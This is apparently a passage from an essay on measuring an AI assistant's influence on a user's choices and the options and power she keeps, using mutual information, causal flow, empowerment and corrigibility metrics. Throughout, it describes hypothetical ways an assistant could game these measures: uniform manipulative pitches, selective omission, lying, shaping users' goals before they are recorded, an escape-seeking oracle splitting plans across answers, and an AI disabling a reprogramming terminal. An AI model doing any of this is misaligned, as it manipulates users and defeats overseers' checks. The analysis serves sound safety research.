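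Unlike all the baselines in Maya's table, the one Jaques and colleagues use keeps the influencer present and hides only which action it took. Averaged over many actions, their score equals the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, which is the average number of bits an observer learns about one action from knowing the other. If the assistant always urged Maya to accept, no matter what she asked, an observer would learn nothing about her choice from knowing the assistant's action. By this measure the assistant would have no influence on her, even if she would have declined without it.

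## Measuring the AI's channel to a person's choices

The distances in the last section compare Maya's choices with her choices under a baseline, and every baseline is open to dispute. A measure from information theory instead compares the effects of the assistant's messages with one another. It treats the assistant as a sender and Maya as a receiver, and measures in bits how much information her choice contains about the message.

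Let M be the assistant's message and C be Maya's choice. Their mutual information is

I(M; C) = Σ P(m, c) log₂ [ P(m, c) / (P(m) P(c)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of message and choice. P(m, c) is how often the pair occurs, and P(m) P(c) is how often it would occur if the choice were unrelated to the message. Mutual information is usually easier to calculate as the average drop in an observer's uncertainty about Maya's choice when the observer learns which message she received.

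In the earlier example, the assistant brings Maya to 60% by talking about career prospects half the time and to 40% by talking about rents the other half. An observer who doesn't know the topic has 1 bit of uncertainty about her choice. Once the observer knows the topic, 0.971 bits remain, so the messages carry 0.029 bits. If the two messages bring her to 90% and 10%, only 0.469 bits remain and the messages carry 0.53. The maximum for a choice between two options is 1 bit, which would require Maya to obey every message.

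### One pitch for everyone

If the assistant always gives the same pitch, the mutual information is zero, even if the pitch moves Maya from 50% to 90%. An assistant under a cap on mutual information could therefore comply by replacing tailored advice with the same hard sell for everyone.

*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information the sender could achieve by choosing how often to use each available message:

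capacity = max over P(m) of I(M; C)

If the assistant could also have stayed silent and left Maya at 50%, the capacity is about 0.15 bits, which the assistant would reach by giving the pitch 54% of the time. If it also has an equally strong argument for declining, which would bring her to 10%, the capacity is 0.53 bits. Capacity therefore detects the influence of the uniform pitch only if the designer lists the other messages the assistant could have sent. If the pitch is the only message listed, the capacity is also zero.

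Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe mutual information as a measure of factual influence and capacity as a measure of potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because capacity can depend on rarely sent messages, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. Sensitivity to such messages has some appeal for a safety limit, since the most manipulative message may be one the assistant has not used yet. But capacity doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves, so a scrupulous assistant and an unscrupulous one have the same capacity if they can produce the same sentences and Maya would respond to them in the same way. A cap on capacity can only restrict what the assistant is able to send, whereas a cap on mutual information restricts its policy.

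Capacity also depends on how often Maya follows the AI's advice, which can change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who follows an AI's advice in some fraction of cases and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. The fraction grows as the AI cultivates the person's reliance. Suppose Maya would otherwise have a 50% chance of accepting. If she follows the advice 20% of the time, "accept" and "decline" bring that chance to 60% and 40%, and the capacity is 0.029 bits. If she follows it 80% of the time, the same two words bring it to 90% and 10%, and the capacity is 0.53 bits. A designer who measured the channel only at deployment would miss this increase. Oberman adds that a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so a check on how far each message shifts their choice will not detect the growing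 reliance.

### Correlation without influence

On rainy mornings the assistant advises Maya to take an umbrella. She takes one because she has already seen the rain through the window. If it rains on half of all days, the advice and her choice share 1 bit of mutual information because the rain causes both, even though the advice has no effect.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, suggest a remedy by comparison with a river. To find out where the water goes, one adds a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and looks for it downstream. To find out where information goes, one sets the message independently of everything that usually determines it and looks for traces in the choice. They build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in whose notation P(c | do(m)) is the probability of choice *c* when somebody forces the message to be *m*. In that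 notation, their *information flow* is

I(M → C) = Σ P(m) P(c | do(m)) log₂ [ P(c | do(m)) / Σ P(m′) P(c | do(m′)) ]

This is ordinary mutual information with forced messages in place of observed ones. If somebody forced the assistant to recommend an umbrella on random days, Maya would still look out of the window and ignore the recommendation, so the flow is zero.

A company can estimate this quantity with a randomised trial of its messages, or sometimes from its ordinary logs. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) shows that correlations come close to causal effects when little information flows from the rest of the system into the variable of interest. An assistant that picks its messages without regard to the user roughly meets this condition, but a personalised assistant does not, because its messages depend on what the user is like.

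Forcing a message in a trial disturbs the system being measured. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that it is unclear how far measures based on intervention describe the undisturbed system. This matters for people because they learn how far to trust a source. If the assistant issued warnings at random for long enough, Maya would stop heeding them, and the trial would understate the effect of its usual warnings. There is also more than one causal version of mutual information. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) discusses one based on how much an intervention changes the uncertainty about the outcome, and points out that it gives different numbers from Ay and Polani's.

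### Setting the facts aside

Now suppose that Maya has no window and relies on the assistant for the weather. It reports truthfully and she acts on the report. Both mutual information and information flow come to 1 bit, so a cap would penalise the assistant for the weather. A designer might prefer to count only what the assistant adds to the facts, and *conditional* mutual information seems to do this. It measures how much the message reveals about the choice to an observer who already knows the facts, W:

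I(M; C | W) = Σ P(w, m, c) log₂ [ P(m, c | w) / (P(m | w) P(c | w)) ]

An observer who knows that it is raining already knows what a faithful assistant will report. The observer therefore learns nothing from the message, and the score is zero.

Unfortunately, any fixed rule for turning facts into messages also scores zero. Suppose that rents in the new city are equally likely to be higher or lower than Maya assumed. An honest assistant tells her either way, which brings her to 40% if they are higher and 60% if they are lower. A selective assistant mentions rents only when they are lower, which brings her to 60%, and otherwise says nothing, which leaves her at 50% if she reads nothing into the silence. An observer who knows the rents can predict what either assistant will do, so both score zero. An assistant that always reported the opposite of the truth would score zero too. Without conditioning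 on the rents, the honest assistant carries 0.029 bits and the selective one 0.007, so a cap on plain mutual information would favour the selective one.

Janzing and colleagues identify this fault in general terms. If the message is a copy of some background fact, conditional mutual information is zero even when the message strongly affects the outcome. They propose instead to cut the wire between sender and receiver, and to feed the loose end with messages drawn at random from the sender's usual mix. The strength of the influence is the KL divergence between what happens with the wire intact and what happens with it cut:

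Σ P(w, m, c) log₂ [ P(c | w, m) / Σ P(c | w, m′) P(m′) ]

They compare this to a vaccine experiment that keeps the number of doses constant but gives them to people at random, regardless of their age or whether they asked for one.

The cut-wire measure can register personalised persuasion that older measures miss. In one example, half of a company's applicants are adventurous and half are cautious. A pitch about nightlife wins over every adventurous applicant and puts off every cautious one, and a pitch about quiet suburbs does the reverse. The assistant gives each applicant the pitch that works, and everybody accepts. Mutual information between pitch and choice is zero because the choice never varies. Ay and Polani's flow is also zero, because half the applicants would accept if they were all given the same pitch, whichever it was. The cut-wire measure gives 1 bit, because half would decline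 if the pitches were shuffled among them. This adapts a logic-gate example that Janzing and colleagues use against the older measures.

The table compares the measures in bits. The background fact is the weather in the first three rows and the applicant's temperament in the fourth. Capacity is calculated for one person whose background fact is fixed.

| Case | Mutual information | Given the background fact | Information flow | Cut wire | Capacity |
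|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya looks out of the window and ignores the advice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She relies on a truthful weather report | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She relies on a report that is always false | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each applicant gets the pitch that works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everybody gets the same pitch (50% → 90%), with silence as the alternative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

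Of the five measures, only capacity detects both kinds of sales pitch, and none distinguishes the truthful weather report from the false one.

Computer security has a similar problem. An attacker can corrupt a program's output by adding to it or removing from it. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure the two separately. *Contamination* is the amount of information about untrusted inputs that reaches the trusted output, given the trusted inputs. *Suppression* is the amount of information about the correct output that is lost.

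In Maya's case, the rents are a trusted input and a payment from the employer to the assistant is an untrusted one. Suppose the employer pays half the time, and payment makes the assistant keep quiet about high rents. When rents are high, whether the assistant mentions them reveals whether it was paid, which is 1 bit. When rents are low, it mentions them with or without payment, which is 0 bits. If rents are high half the time, the contamination averages 0.5 bits. If the employer always paid, the contamination would be zero, for the same reason that the uniform pitch scores zero.

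Suppression, as a measure of omitted truths, assumes that the user knows how the program works. Clarkson and Schneider count an output with its digits reversed as complete, because a user who knows the program can restore the order. By this standard the selective assistant suppresses nothing, since someone who knows its habits can infer from its silence that rents are high. It would suppress information only if its silence could also mean something else, such as that it has no figures. Maya probably does not know its habits, so the measure understates what she loses.

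### Conversations that go both ways

In a long conversation, Maya's choices also affect the assistant's messages. An assistant that repeats today whatever she said yesterday will produce messages that correlate strongly with her opinions, although all of the information has flowed from her to it. *Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. It adds up, over the steps of the conversation, what the assistant's messages so far reveal about her latest choice, beyond what her own earlier choices reveal:

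I(M₁…Mₙ → C₁…Cₙ) = Σ I(M₁…Mᵢ ; Cᵢ | C₁…Cᵢ₋₁)

The flow from the assistant to Maya and the flow from Maya to the assistant add up to the total mutual information. If Maya flips a coin each day to decide her opinion, and the assistant repeats the result the next day, then the total over two days is 1 bit, all of which flows from Maya to the assistant.

Directed information has two serious gaps as a measure for an assistant in daily use, though it seems to be the natural choice. One gap appears when two parties copy each other, a case that Janzing and colleagues consider. In an example of this, Maya says that she wants to move, the assistant repeats it back, and she takes her next opinion from what it said. Her past opinions predict her next one perfectly, so the assistant's messages add nothing to the prediction and the directed information is zero. If the assistant's agreement is what stops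 her from having second thoughts, the measure misses its entire effect.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, generalise directed information to any two stretches of an interaction. They use it to define an agent's *plasticity*, the extent to which what it observes shapes what it does. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, which is the environment's influence on the agent, measured the same way. If we treat Maya as the agent and the assistant as her environment, her openness to its messages equals its power over her choices.

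But they also find that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment. By this measure, an assistant that chose the most persuasive reply at every turn, and always gave the same reply in the same situation, would have no influence on Maya, even if it adapted every reply to what she had said. Abel and colleagues explain that such an environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent has no alternatives to react to. They expect a variant based on the agent's beliefs or memories to solve this problem, because an agent that can't remember the whole exchange may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable. They leave the details to future work.

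### Influence that bypasses perception

Maya might accept less influence through channels she can't perceive than through conversation. Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI safety, offers a way to measure the former in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the world into four parts:

- the *viscera* (V), the inside of a living system, such as Maya's thoughts
- the *active boundary* (A), through which the system acts, such as her speech
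- the *passive boundary* (P), through which it perceives, such as her eyes and ears
- the *environment* (E), which is everything else, including the assistant.

*Infiltration* is information that gets from the environment into the viscera or the actions without passing through perception:

Infiltration = Agg over t of I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Agg is a way of combining the time steps, such as an average or a maximum. At each step, the formula measures whether knowing the environment would still help predict Maya's next state, given everything about her present state, including what she perceives. If somebody used a magnetic device to change her mood without her sensing it, knowing whether the device was on would help, so infiltration would be positive.

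The formula's result depends heavily on which probability distribution over possible histories of the world the designer assumes. Infiltration is zero if the device is never on in those histories, however easily somebody could switch it on, and also if it is always on, as with the uniform pitch. A designer could derive the distribution from a causal model of the devices, people and programs that might act on Maya, and test the boundary by intervening on them. That would make the assumptions explicit, but someone would still have to decide which threats to include in the model.

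An AI assistant raises a larger difficulty. The formula takes what Maya perceives as given, and a lie reaches her through her eyes or ears like any other sentence, so a conversation that talked her out of her savings would involve no infiltration. Critch adds that crossing the boundary does not violate it if the crossing respects the system's own rule for making decisions, as when two paramecia both open up to exchange DNA. But Maya's rule includes learning from what people tell her, and a skilful liar uses that rule. A limit on infiltration could prohibit an AI from interfering directly with someone's brain, but limiting persuasion through ordinary speech would require other measures.

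### The channel from the person to the AI

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has applied channel capacity in the opposite direction. His *policy-modification corrigibility* measures how much a person can change an AI:

max over P(human policy) of I( human policy now ; AI policy later )

The calculation takes the current situation and the AI's current policy as given. If Maya can reliably get the assistant to adopt any of four policies by telling it what she wants, the score is 2 bits. If it ignores her, the score is zero. The formula compares policies, not actions, so a fixed habit of copying her adds nothing to the score.

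Turner illustrates the measure with a room whose walls a person and an AI can paint red or blue, and a terminal through which the person can reprogram the AI. The score falls as the AI becomes more likely to force one colour whatever the person does, and it is minimal if the AI does force one colour or disables the terminal at the start. Persuasion does not lower the score, because the person could adopt a policy of ignoring persuasion. Turner distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in a similar way. Sales talk is persuasion if people who like red shoes end up buying red ones and people who like blue shoes buy blue ones, but manipulation if everybody buys red shoes whatever they wanted.

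This suggests that a useful test for the uniform pitch is whether Maya's choice still varies with what she wants. But the score has large gaps as a limit on influence, and Turner points out some of them himself. An AI that always does the opposite of what a person asks can score as well as one that obeys, since both respond to the instruction. An AI that kills the person just before adopting the requested policy also scores well. Turner doesn't consider the measure safe for a smart AI to optimise.

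A high score doesn't guarantee a small channel in the other direction either. Abel and colleagues prove that the actual flows in the two directions trade off, because their sum over the same stretch of interaction cannot exceed a limit set by how many different signals each side can send. But if Maya and the assistant can both write whatever they like, that limit is high enough for both flows to be large.

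### Oracles with a short list of answers

The simplest way to enforce a cap on capacity is to limit what the AI can say. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study *oracles*, AIs that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one possible answer would let it do so. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* may answer only from a list that its designers have checked.

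If an oracle must choose from a list of *n* answers, each answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 answers carries at most 10. This limit holds no matter how intelligent the oracle is or how suggestible the reader is, and it requires no model of either. No other measure in this section has this guarantee. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest permitting more general answers by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but nobody knows how to make that estimate with confidence.

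The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Suppose that designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second for the rest, but each might supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this arrangement only if someone can check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. They also require that each oracle aim only to maximize its reward for the current answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a plan over several answers.

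Even a short answer can bring about what it predicts. If an oracle names the stock that will rise most, investors may buy it and make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask a low-bandwidth oracle, because the oracle determines the outcome more than it describes it. Maya's question is often of this type. If she asks "Will I take the job?" and tends to believe the reply, a one-bit answer could decide whether she takes it.

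Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, limits the AI's incentives but not the length of its answers. The oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when a machine hides its answer from everyone and later checks it against events. It therefore answers as if nobody will read the answer, and gains nothing by manipulating readers. But its answers still affect them. In a simulation, a company that would have earned a profit of 6 if nobody had seen the forecast earned 7.8, or 30% more, after the oracle publicly predicted 6.

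### Bits and stakes

A yes-or-no answer from an AI assistant carries at most 1 bit, whether Maya asked about lunch or surgery. If the assistant chooses the font for her CV from 1,024 candidates and she always accepts its choice, it transmits 10 bits. By this measure, the assistant influences her at least ten times as much when it picks the font as when it advises her on whether to have surgery. This seems to me the most serious objection to capping influence in bits, because a cap low enough to restrict advice about surgery would prohibit almost any help with trivial matters.

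*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves two results about the channel from a person's actions to the world. First, the channel's capacity can be arbitrarily large even if all of it concerns details irrelevant to any goal the person might have. Second, if somebody changes the world so that pursuing each goal produces the outcome of another, the mutual information between goals and outcomes stays the same, although the person now achieves none of their goals. The second result also applies to advice. If half of all patients need an operation and everyone follows the assistant, its advice carries 1 bit whether it is always correct or always wrong.

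One response is to weight the bits by their consequences. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which it could reduce a person's expected loss if the person used it optimally. Mutual information is a special case of this value, for one particular way of scoring losses. Suppose that a wrong decision about surgery means a loss of 1,000 units, a wrong decision about lunch means a loss of 1, and the person starts at even odds on both. A perfectly reliable answer carries 1 bit in either case, but it reduces the expected loss by 500 units for surgery and by 0.5 for lunch.

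This puts the two decisions in a sensible order, but it does not yet give a good cap. The definition assumes that people use advice optimally, and someone who knew that an adviser was always wrong could do the opposite. The value of the wrong advice is therefore also 500, even though trusting it would raise a patient's expected loss from 500 to 1,000. The same paper acknowledges that people misread AI recommendations or give them too much or too little weight, so a realistic measure would have to use what people actually do with the advice.

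A cap on value would also restrict the best advice most, since a correct warning about surgery is worth far more than a lunch recommendation. The designer could avoid this by counting only losses, but the cap would then limit harm, and the number of bits would no longer matter. Someone would have to decide how much each loss counts. If Maya decides, the assistant may be able to change the losses by changing what she cares about. If the developer decides, the cap protects what the developer thinks is important to her.

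A cruder scheme, in which the developer sorts decisions into a few classes by their stakes, might work better in practice. The AI could have a wide channel for choices about fonts and lunches and a narrow one for choices about surgery, savings and votes. This needs only a rough ranking of stakes, which people with different values could probably agree on. But a narrow channel restricts good medical advice as much as bad, and the assistant would need to recognise when a conversation about lunch had turned into one about an eating disorder.

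Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure how likely a person would be to attain each of a range of goals if she pursued it. They prove that when these probabilities are high, her goals and what happens must share at least a certain amount of mutual information, but that no amount of mutual information guarantees that she attains any of her goals.

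## Measuring the options and power a person keeps

A limit on influence could protect what Maya can do without restricting what the assistant says. Suppose that by the end of the month she can accept the offer, stay in her present job, get the new employer to let her work remotely, or go back to college. If the assistant forgets to send her college application, she loses one of these four options, but she loses none if it talks her into the offer, even though she may then be almost certain to accept. A measure of options can limit influence only if it counts persuasion as well as lost options.

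### Counting options and valuing them

The crudest measure is the number of options a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) show in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions for ranking sets of options by freedom must rank them by how many options they contain.

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
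2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The first condition makes "accept" alone tie with "stay" alone. If we add college to both, the third condition makes "accept or college" tie with "stay or college". Repeating such swaps shows that all two-option menus tie. The second condition ranks a two-option menu above a one-option menu. Adding another option to both menus then shows that three options rank above two, and so on for larger menus.

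Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting rule naive. It assigns as much freedom to a choice among four near-identical posts in one office as to a choice among Maya's four very different futures. Economists have since proposed counting only the options that matter in a given comparison, or measuring how wide a range the options span. These measures don't capture influence, because they all depend on which options Maya has and not on how she chooses among them.

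A count also gives no reason to value options that one will never use. Uncertainty about one's future tastes is such a reason, and Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, builds a theory on it. He studies people who choose a menu now and a single item from it later. They rate a menu at least as highly as any part of it, and they may rate two menus combined above either one alone. His theorem represents them as if they were unsure what they will want. We can write the value of a menu A as

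V(A) = Σ p(s) × max over x in A of u(x, s)

where *s* is a taste the person might turn out to have, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is what option *x* is worth to someone with that taste.

Suppose that next month Maya is equally likely to feel adventurous or homesick. If she feels adventurous, accepting is worth 10 to her and staying is worth 4. If she feels homesick, accepting is worth 0 and staying is worth 8. Committing today to accept is worth 5 on average, and committing to stay is worth 6. Keeping both options open until then is worth 9 on average, since she will get either 10 or 8. The extra 3 over committing to stay is *option value*, the value of keeping both options open, whichever she chooses.

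If the assistant loses the offer letter, the menu's value drops from 9 to 6. If it misleads Maya into accepting even when she feels homesick, the value stays at 9, because the formula assumes that she will pick what suits her. If it makes her certain to be adventurous, the value rises to 10. An assistant told to keep the menu's value high would therefore have a reason to settle her tastes for her. Telling it to protect the option value instead would work a little better, because that value falls from 3 to zero when her tastes are settled. But it also falls to zero when she makes up her own mind.

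Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, measures what people actually choose. His measure is the entropy of the proportions in which they pick the alternatives:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

He applies it to American presidential elections. The popular votes of 1860 and 1912, split among several candidates, score highest at 1.87 bits, and the landslide of 1964 scores 0.98. If we apply it to Maya's choice distribution, an even chance of accepting gives 1 bit and a 90% chance gives 0.47, so persuasion does change the score.

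Entropy reflects other things too. Maya would also score 0.47 bits if she had thought the offer over and were 90% decided, and an assistant could raise her score to a full bit by confusing her. Pushing her from 90% for the offer to 90% against it would not change the score. Suppes discusses a similar objection, that a vote of 90% to 10% may follow a free and serious campaign. He grants that the objection has some merit, but expects free conditions to produce mixed results in most cases, and adds that results are easier to measure than conditions. His expectation is reasonable for an electorate, whose members can be expected to disagree, but much less so for one person. He also says that entropy doesn't show whether anyone intended the result, just as a body's speed doesn't show what forces set it moving.

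### Reachability and attainable utility

AI researchers have built similar measures to stop agents from doing needless damage. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in their paper on the sushi and the vase, compares the states of the world that an agent could still reach with those it could have reached in the baseline:

loss = average over states s of max( R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0 )

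R runs from 0, for an unreachable state, to 1. If Maya's four futures are the only states and one becomes unreachable, the loss is 1/4. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with auxiliary goals. It estimates how well the agent could pursue each goal after an action and after doing nothing, and penalises any difference, whether a gain or a loss.

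Both measures describe what the agent can bring about, which may differ from what a person can. Suppose the assistant has locked Maya out of her email but can still send any of the four letters that would settle her future. All four futures remain reachable, and the assistant can still pursue any goal concerning them, so both measures may show no loss. The measures can miss persuasion too. An assistant that has talked Maya into the offer could perhaps talk her out of it again, leaving every outcome within its reach, and the more persuasive it is, the less the measures penalise it for persuading her.

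### Empowerment

*Empowerment* applies the calculation to the person. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to future states of the world:

empowerment = max over P(action) of I(action ; future state)

Here Maya is the sender and the world is the receiver. If every action has a definite result, her empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinct outcomes she can bring about. If she can reach four outcomes, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant lets the deadlines for college and remote work pass, she can only accept or stay, and has 1 bit. A second way of reaching the same outcome adds nothing. If the assistant then garbles one instruction in ten, so that she gets the other option instead of the one she asked for, her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

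The formula doesn't include what Maya wants, which has made it attractive as an objective for assistants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe two attempts to use it this way. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues added the human's empowerment to an assistant's reward, using the diversity of reachable final states as a proxy. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues scaled up the idea.

Now suppose the assistant spends an evening talking Maya into the offer, until she would accept with probability 97% and take each of the other options with probability 1%. Her menu still has four entries and her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the formula takes the maximum over every way she could act, including ways she no longer would. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising behaviour as a device for scoring a situation, not a model of what the person will do. Maya would have as much empowerment if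 she obeyed the assistant in everything as if she ignored it, provided she could take the same actions in both cases.

One could use Maya's actual behaviour in place of the maximum. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant, called *effective empowerment*. If Maya was at first equally likely to take each of the four options, the conversation lowers her effective empowerment from 2 bits to 0.24. But where actions have definite results, effective empowerment is just the entropy of her choices, and it has the same fault as Suppes's measure. Someone who knows what she wants and reliably does it scores zero, and an assistant that tried to maximise the score would prefer her to act at random.

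### Power as the ability to attain goals

A number of bits does not tell Maya whether she can get what she is after. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore start from a list of goals that a person might have, whether or not she has them. For each goal *g*, C(g) is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. Her power is

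I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1

If Maya can attain any of *k* goals with certainty and without delay, her power is log₂ *k* bits. Her four futures therefore give 2 bits, as before, and having only two of them would give 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms, which serve four purposes.

- The names of goals do not matter, a better chance at any goal means more power, and adding a goal that she cannot attain changes nothing. Together with an independence condition much like the third one on menus, these axioms force the measure to add up a separate contribution from each goal.
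- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The reason is that a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The contribution of a goal therefore has to grow faster and faster as C(g) rises.
- Delaying all goals alike must not change which of two situations gives more power. Of the functions that are left, only C(g)^ζ has this property.
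- If two parts of life do not affect each other, a person's power over both together is the sum of her power over each. This requires the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because a person with no control over *k* equally likely outcomes then scores as far below zero as a person with complete control scores above it.

The measure's preference for reliable goals makes it awkward to use as a limit on influence. Suppose Maya has a 50% chance of managing the move if she tries and a 50% chance of keeping her present job if she tries. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squared chances is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An assistant that helps with the move and neglects her present job might change the chances to 90% and 10%, which raises the sum to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. By this measure the assistant has empowered her, although it has made keeping her job nearly hopeless.

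Unlike empowerment, the measure can take human limitations into account. Suppose Maya is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option that serves her goal as any other single option on the menu. With six options, she gets what she wants 60% of the time and her power is 1.09 bits. With twenty, she gets it 28% of the time and her power falls to 0.65 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options, but Heitzig and Potham show that their system would stop at about six in this case. Their system would also sometimes ask for confirmation. For example, if people give the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%, it asks once before acting.

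For the same reason, the measure can detect some kinds of steering. C(g) depends on a model of how Maya behaves when she has goal *g*. Suppose the assistant falsely tells her that her present employer is about to close. Even if her goal were to stay, she would now probably leave, and would attain that goal perhaps 10% of the time. The sum over the four goals falls from 4 to 3.01 and her power from 2 bits to 1.59, though all four options are still open. The measure shows this drop only if the model of her behaviour includes the effect of the lie, and the assistant that told the lie may also supply the model.

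Deception does not always lower the measure, either. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system maximising it might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. Suppose Maya and a friend would each enjoy the new city only if the other moved too, and each doubts the other will. An assistant could tell each that the other has already decided to move. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power overall. They suggest that a designer could discourage the lying by penalising the gap between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and the system's own predictions.

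Heitzig and Potham also warn that the choice of goals can distort the measure, for instance if the list contains many more variations of some goals than of others. If Maya's list has only "move" and "stay", an assistant that makes staying impossible takes away 1 bit, which is all she has. If the list has an entry for each of eight neighbourhoods in the new city and one for staying, the same act takes away only 0.17 of her 3.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to choose a list. The result would then depend on how finely the system's model of the world divides up neighbourhoods and jobs.

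A person's power may be high only because the assistant is working. In the earlier reliance case, Maya has high power while the assistant works but would miss her deadline if it fell silent. Heitzig and Potham propose making the system plan as if, at each step, there were a small probability that it would break down or even start to minimise her power. It would then have a reason to keep her able to manage without it. They also mention using power as a constraint on a system that pursues something else, so that it must not let long-term human power fall below the starting level. They caution that there may be no available policy that satisfies this rule.

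### From attaining goals to empowerment

In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected this measure to empowerment by a chain of inequalities. The connecting link is *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. The chain runs:

floor from power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to events ≤ empowerment

Each inequality has a fairly intuitive reason.

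1. If Maya usually attains whichever goal she pursues, an observer can guess the goal from the outcome. Suppose that she has one of two goals with equal probability and attains either 90% of the time. The observer can then guess correctly at least 90% of the time, and an inequality due to the information theorist Robert Fano guarantees that the outcome carries at least 0.53 bits about her goal.
2. Her goal affects the world only through her actions. Events therefore cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions pass on.
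3. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that any way of acting could pass on, and her actual way of acting is one of those.

A guarantee that Maya can attain her goals therefore also guarantees something about the other quantities, at least when the goals exclude one another. The earlier results about irrelevant details and swapped outcomes imply that the reverse does not hold, and two small examples show how large the gaps can be.

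The first example has four goals, three steps, and two interfaces for the assistant to choose between. One interface is a board of seven switches that affect nothing anyone cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so she has eight options, or 3 bits of empowerment, which adds up to 9 bits over three steps. But the assistant blocks everything that would lead to any of the four goals, so she attains none of them and goal revelation is zero. The other interface freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal she tries for. She can set off one of four goals at one of three steps, or do nothing, which makes thirteen distinct histories and 3.70 bits of empowerment. Goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would still choose the switches, because 9 bits is more than 3.70.

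In the second example, she has two goals. 90% of the time the interface delivers the one she pursues, and otherwise it fails. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. It would still be 0.9 bits if the interface always delivered the other goal when it worked, even though she would then never get what she wants.

The measures also disagree in randomly generated situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 of these, set up so that neither fault could occur. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. When situations were compared fifty at a time, the same one scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation 58% of the time, and on both goal revelation and the floor 42% of the time. A designer therefore could not simply swap one measure for another, even in these favourable conditions.

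Goal revelation detects the steering that empowerment misses. If Maya accepts the offer no matter which of the four futures she wants, her goal can't be inferred from the outcome, and goal revelation falls from 2 bits to zero. A company could estimate a lower limit for goal revelation from its usage records, using the share of people who attained their goals and the average number of listed goals that each outcome satisfied. With four goals and outcomes that each satisfy one of them, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits if 90% of people attain their goals. If the assistant sends everyone to the same outcome, only 25% attain theirs and the lower limit is zero.

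Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this statistic for monitoring how much power users keep. They advise against training a system on it, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. The statistic also depends on a record of what each person was pursuing, so an assistant would score very well if it persuaded people to want what it offered before recording their goals.

### The queen and her servants

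The corrigibility formula that Max Harms proposed in 2024 multiplies his similarity term by a different measure of power. This measure is how much better the world turns out, by a person's own values, when her action comes from those values than when it comes from values drawn at random.

In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time.

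1. Combining the two sources of error, she gets pizza with probability 64.5% and each of the others with probability 17.75%. By her own values this is worth 44.5 on average.
2. If her order came from random values, each food would be equally likely, and the meal would be worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3.
3. Her power is the difference, about 31.

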